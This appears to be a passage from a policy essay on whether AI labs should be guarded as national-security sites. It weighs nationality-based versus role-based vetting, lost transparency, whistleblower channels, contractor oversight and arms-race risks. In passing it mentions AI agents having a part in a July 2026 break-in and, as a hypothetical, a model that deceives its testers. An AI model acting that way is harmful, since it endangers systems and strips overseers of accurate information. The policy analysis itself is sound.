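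The senators' better argument is that China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so even a loyal researcher with parents in China could face pressure that a colleague from Ohio would not. Such researchers might want protection from that pressure more than anyone.

Nationality would be a crude way to find thieves even if Chinese employees were twice as likely as others to steal for a foreign state. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees from China and 2,000 others, and that two people in each group would steal. Dismissing everyone from China would remove two thieves and 998 honest people, and leave the two thieves in the other group.

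A ban on Chinese nationals wouldn't have kept out the engineer accused at OpenAI, whose alleged contact, CBS News reported, was a member of the Saudi royal family. A ban on all foreigners wouldn't have stopped Robert Hanssen or Ana Montes, American officials who spied for Moscow and Havana.

The alternative is to vet people according to what they can access. A lab would identify the jobs that give access to model weights or its most valuable methods, and check everyone in those jobs equally often, regardless of nationality. It would ask about undisclosed employers, foreign offers and debts, and give staff a safe way to report that someone is pressuring them or their family. Ding's second job was a better warning sign than his nationality, which he shared with many colleagues who stole nothing.

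Role-based vetting would still have some bias. People with foreign relatives will always spend longer answering questions about them, and an investigator can misread an ordinary friendship. A lab would need to explain any refusal and allow an appeal. But fewer people would be vetted, and most foreign researchers would keep their jobs.

### Would the public know less?

Labs are already quite closed. OpenAI didn't tell the public about its 2023 breach for more than a year, and the leading companies no longer publish their best training methods. A government lockdown would therefore reduce openness less than it might seem to.

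Treating labs as security sites could end some useful practices. Labs publish reports on their models' dangers, let outsiders test some models before release, and sometimes describe accidents in detail. Many of these testers are academics or foreigners, who might never get a clearance. If they lose access, only the company and the agencies helping it would judge whether a model is safe.

Secrecy rules could have given OpenAI a reason not to explain its agents' part in the July 2026 break-in, although Hugging Face would still have known about the break-in itself. Under such rules, the public might never learn of an accident that stayed inside a lab.

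Whistleblowers would face a greater change. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him for sharing a safety document. If the government had classified that document, he might also have faced prosecution. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but a state law can't permit anyone to reveal what the federal government has classified.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to protect dissent inside a secret government-run programme. She proposes a channel that must resolve safety complaints, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for employees so they can remain anonymous. Federal whistleblower law requires employees to show a "substantial and specific danger", but she would require only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

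For emergencies, she suggests adapting a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. With a similar system, officials could learn about a dangerous model much faster than they would from a leak to a newspaper. The public would learn nothing from it, though, and officials who want the project to succeed may prefer not to act.

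### Security as a safety measure

Many people who worry about AI safety favour tighter security despite these drawbacks. When a lab discovers that its model helps people make weapons, it can retrain the model, block certain requests or withdraw it. None of this affects a stolen copy, and the thief can strip out its safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that someone could also steal a model the lab uses only internally, so deciding not to release a model doesn't guarantee that outsiders can't use it.

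The Star's article gives the opposing view, held by Meta and others in 2024, that the AI systems of the time posed little danger and that sharing code let engineers everywhere find and fix problems. That view was easier to defend when models could do less harm. It is still a fair argument for publishing tools and test results, but a published model, like a stolen one, can't be recalled.

The safety argument for keeping model weights secret is convincing. It is much weaker for secrecy about what goes wrong, because a thief gains little from learning that a model deceived its testers. Some cases are harder, since a full account of an accident might reveal a valuable training method or a software flaw that others could exploit. Security researchers often wait to publish the details of such flaws until the maker has fixed them. Labs could delay accident reports in the same way, as long as someone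 other than the lab decides when to publish them.

### Protection without oversight

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, told Marketplace that AI companies handle technology key to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors. She said some labs might not want that kind of governance.

An American contractor that holds classified information must let the government inspect its facilities, disclose foreign ownership and run an insider-threat programme. A contractor that handles sensitive defence data must report a cyber incident within 72 hours. A lab with a defence contract takes on these duties too, but they mainly cover the government's information rather than the rest of the company. The public text of the White House's June 2026 memorandum offers willing labs help but sets no minimum security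 standard in return.

The labs can fairly reply that some oversight of contractors exists to stop them from overcharging taxpayers, which is no reason to audit a company that sells chatbots to the public. But that reason does apply to a lab whose security the public helps pay for. The simplest remedy would be to attach conditions to the help. A lab that wants the NSA's warnings could agree to report its breaches promptly and let independent auditors check its defences.

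### When a lab becomes a military supplier

The more a government protects a lab, the harder it is to tell the lab from a military supplier. Clearances let the government decide who may hold certain jobs. Classified contracts create teams whose work most of their colleagues, and perhaps some directors, can't examine. A security partnership gives an intelligence agency regular contact with the lab's engineers. The NSA, which helps defend labs, also wants early access to their models for testing.

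A lab's foreign employees can become an issue in its disputes with customers. According to an extract on Slashdot, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers in March 2026 that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Defense Department's conflict with the company.

Foreign customers may also trust American labs less. American officials distrust Chinese technology companies partly because of China's policy of military-civil fusion. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in India could reasonably distrust an American lab for the same reason if its staff hold clearances and an intelligence agency helps guard its servers. American companies are freer than Chinese ones to refuse their government, but a customer abroad would find it hard to check whether they had.

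Several rules could keep the two roles further apart:

- An agency that helps to defend a lab could be barred from using that access to collect intelligence about its customers.
- Classified work could go to a separate unit, so that the rest of the company would not need clearances.
- The lab could publish how many jobs require a clearance and which agencies it works with.
- A civilian agency could run safety tests and share the results with intelligence agencies only when they need them.

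These rules have their own drawbacks. A separate unit can duplicate work, and publishing the names of partner agencies gives spies a small clue about where to look. The rules would also be hard to enforce in secret settings without an independent enforcer.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government-run project have a board of technical experts, to which Congress would give legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Internal auditors would examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. The board could also be useful for protected private labs, but it would need members willing to stop work that both the company and the military want to finish.

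### Would a lockdown speed up an arms race?

Treating labs as security sites could also harm everyone. When one country visibly puts its AI labs under guard, its rivals may conclude that it is building a weapon and hurry to build their own. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself look threatening to others.

Halting publication has alerted a rival before. American and British scientists stopped publishing on nuclear fission to keep their work secret. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and in 1942 wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

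But Soviet intelligence had already learned of the British bomb project from spies the year before, and material from spies inside the Manhattan Project later helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner. Poor security can therefore speed up a race at least as much as visible secrecy. A country that expects its rival to steal each advance also has little reason to slow down for safety, because it can't count on keeping its lead.

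Advocates of a lockdown can also argue that the race has already started. China has made recruiting AI scientists a national priority, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort. If both governments already see AI as a race, extra guards at data centres will probably not change either government's view.

That answer works well for ordinary security measures, but less well for a national project that politicians describe as a race to superintelligence. Banks and chipmakers guard their secrets without alarming foreign governments, and few people would notice better access controls. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects that such a national project could face threats of military action or sabotage in its final stages. She wants its leaders to plan for this from the start and to be ready to abandon the race in favor of diplomacy.

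Secrecy would also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach, since neither side could see whether the other was complying. Her proposed project would work on ways to verify compliance, including controls built into AI chips. Even if both governments complied, they would still need some security, because a third party could steal the models they had agreed not to use.
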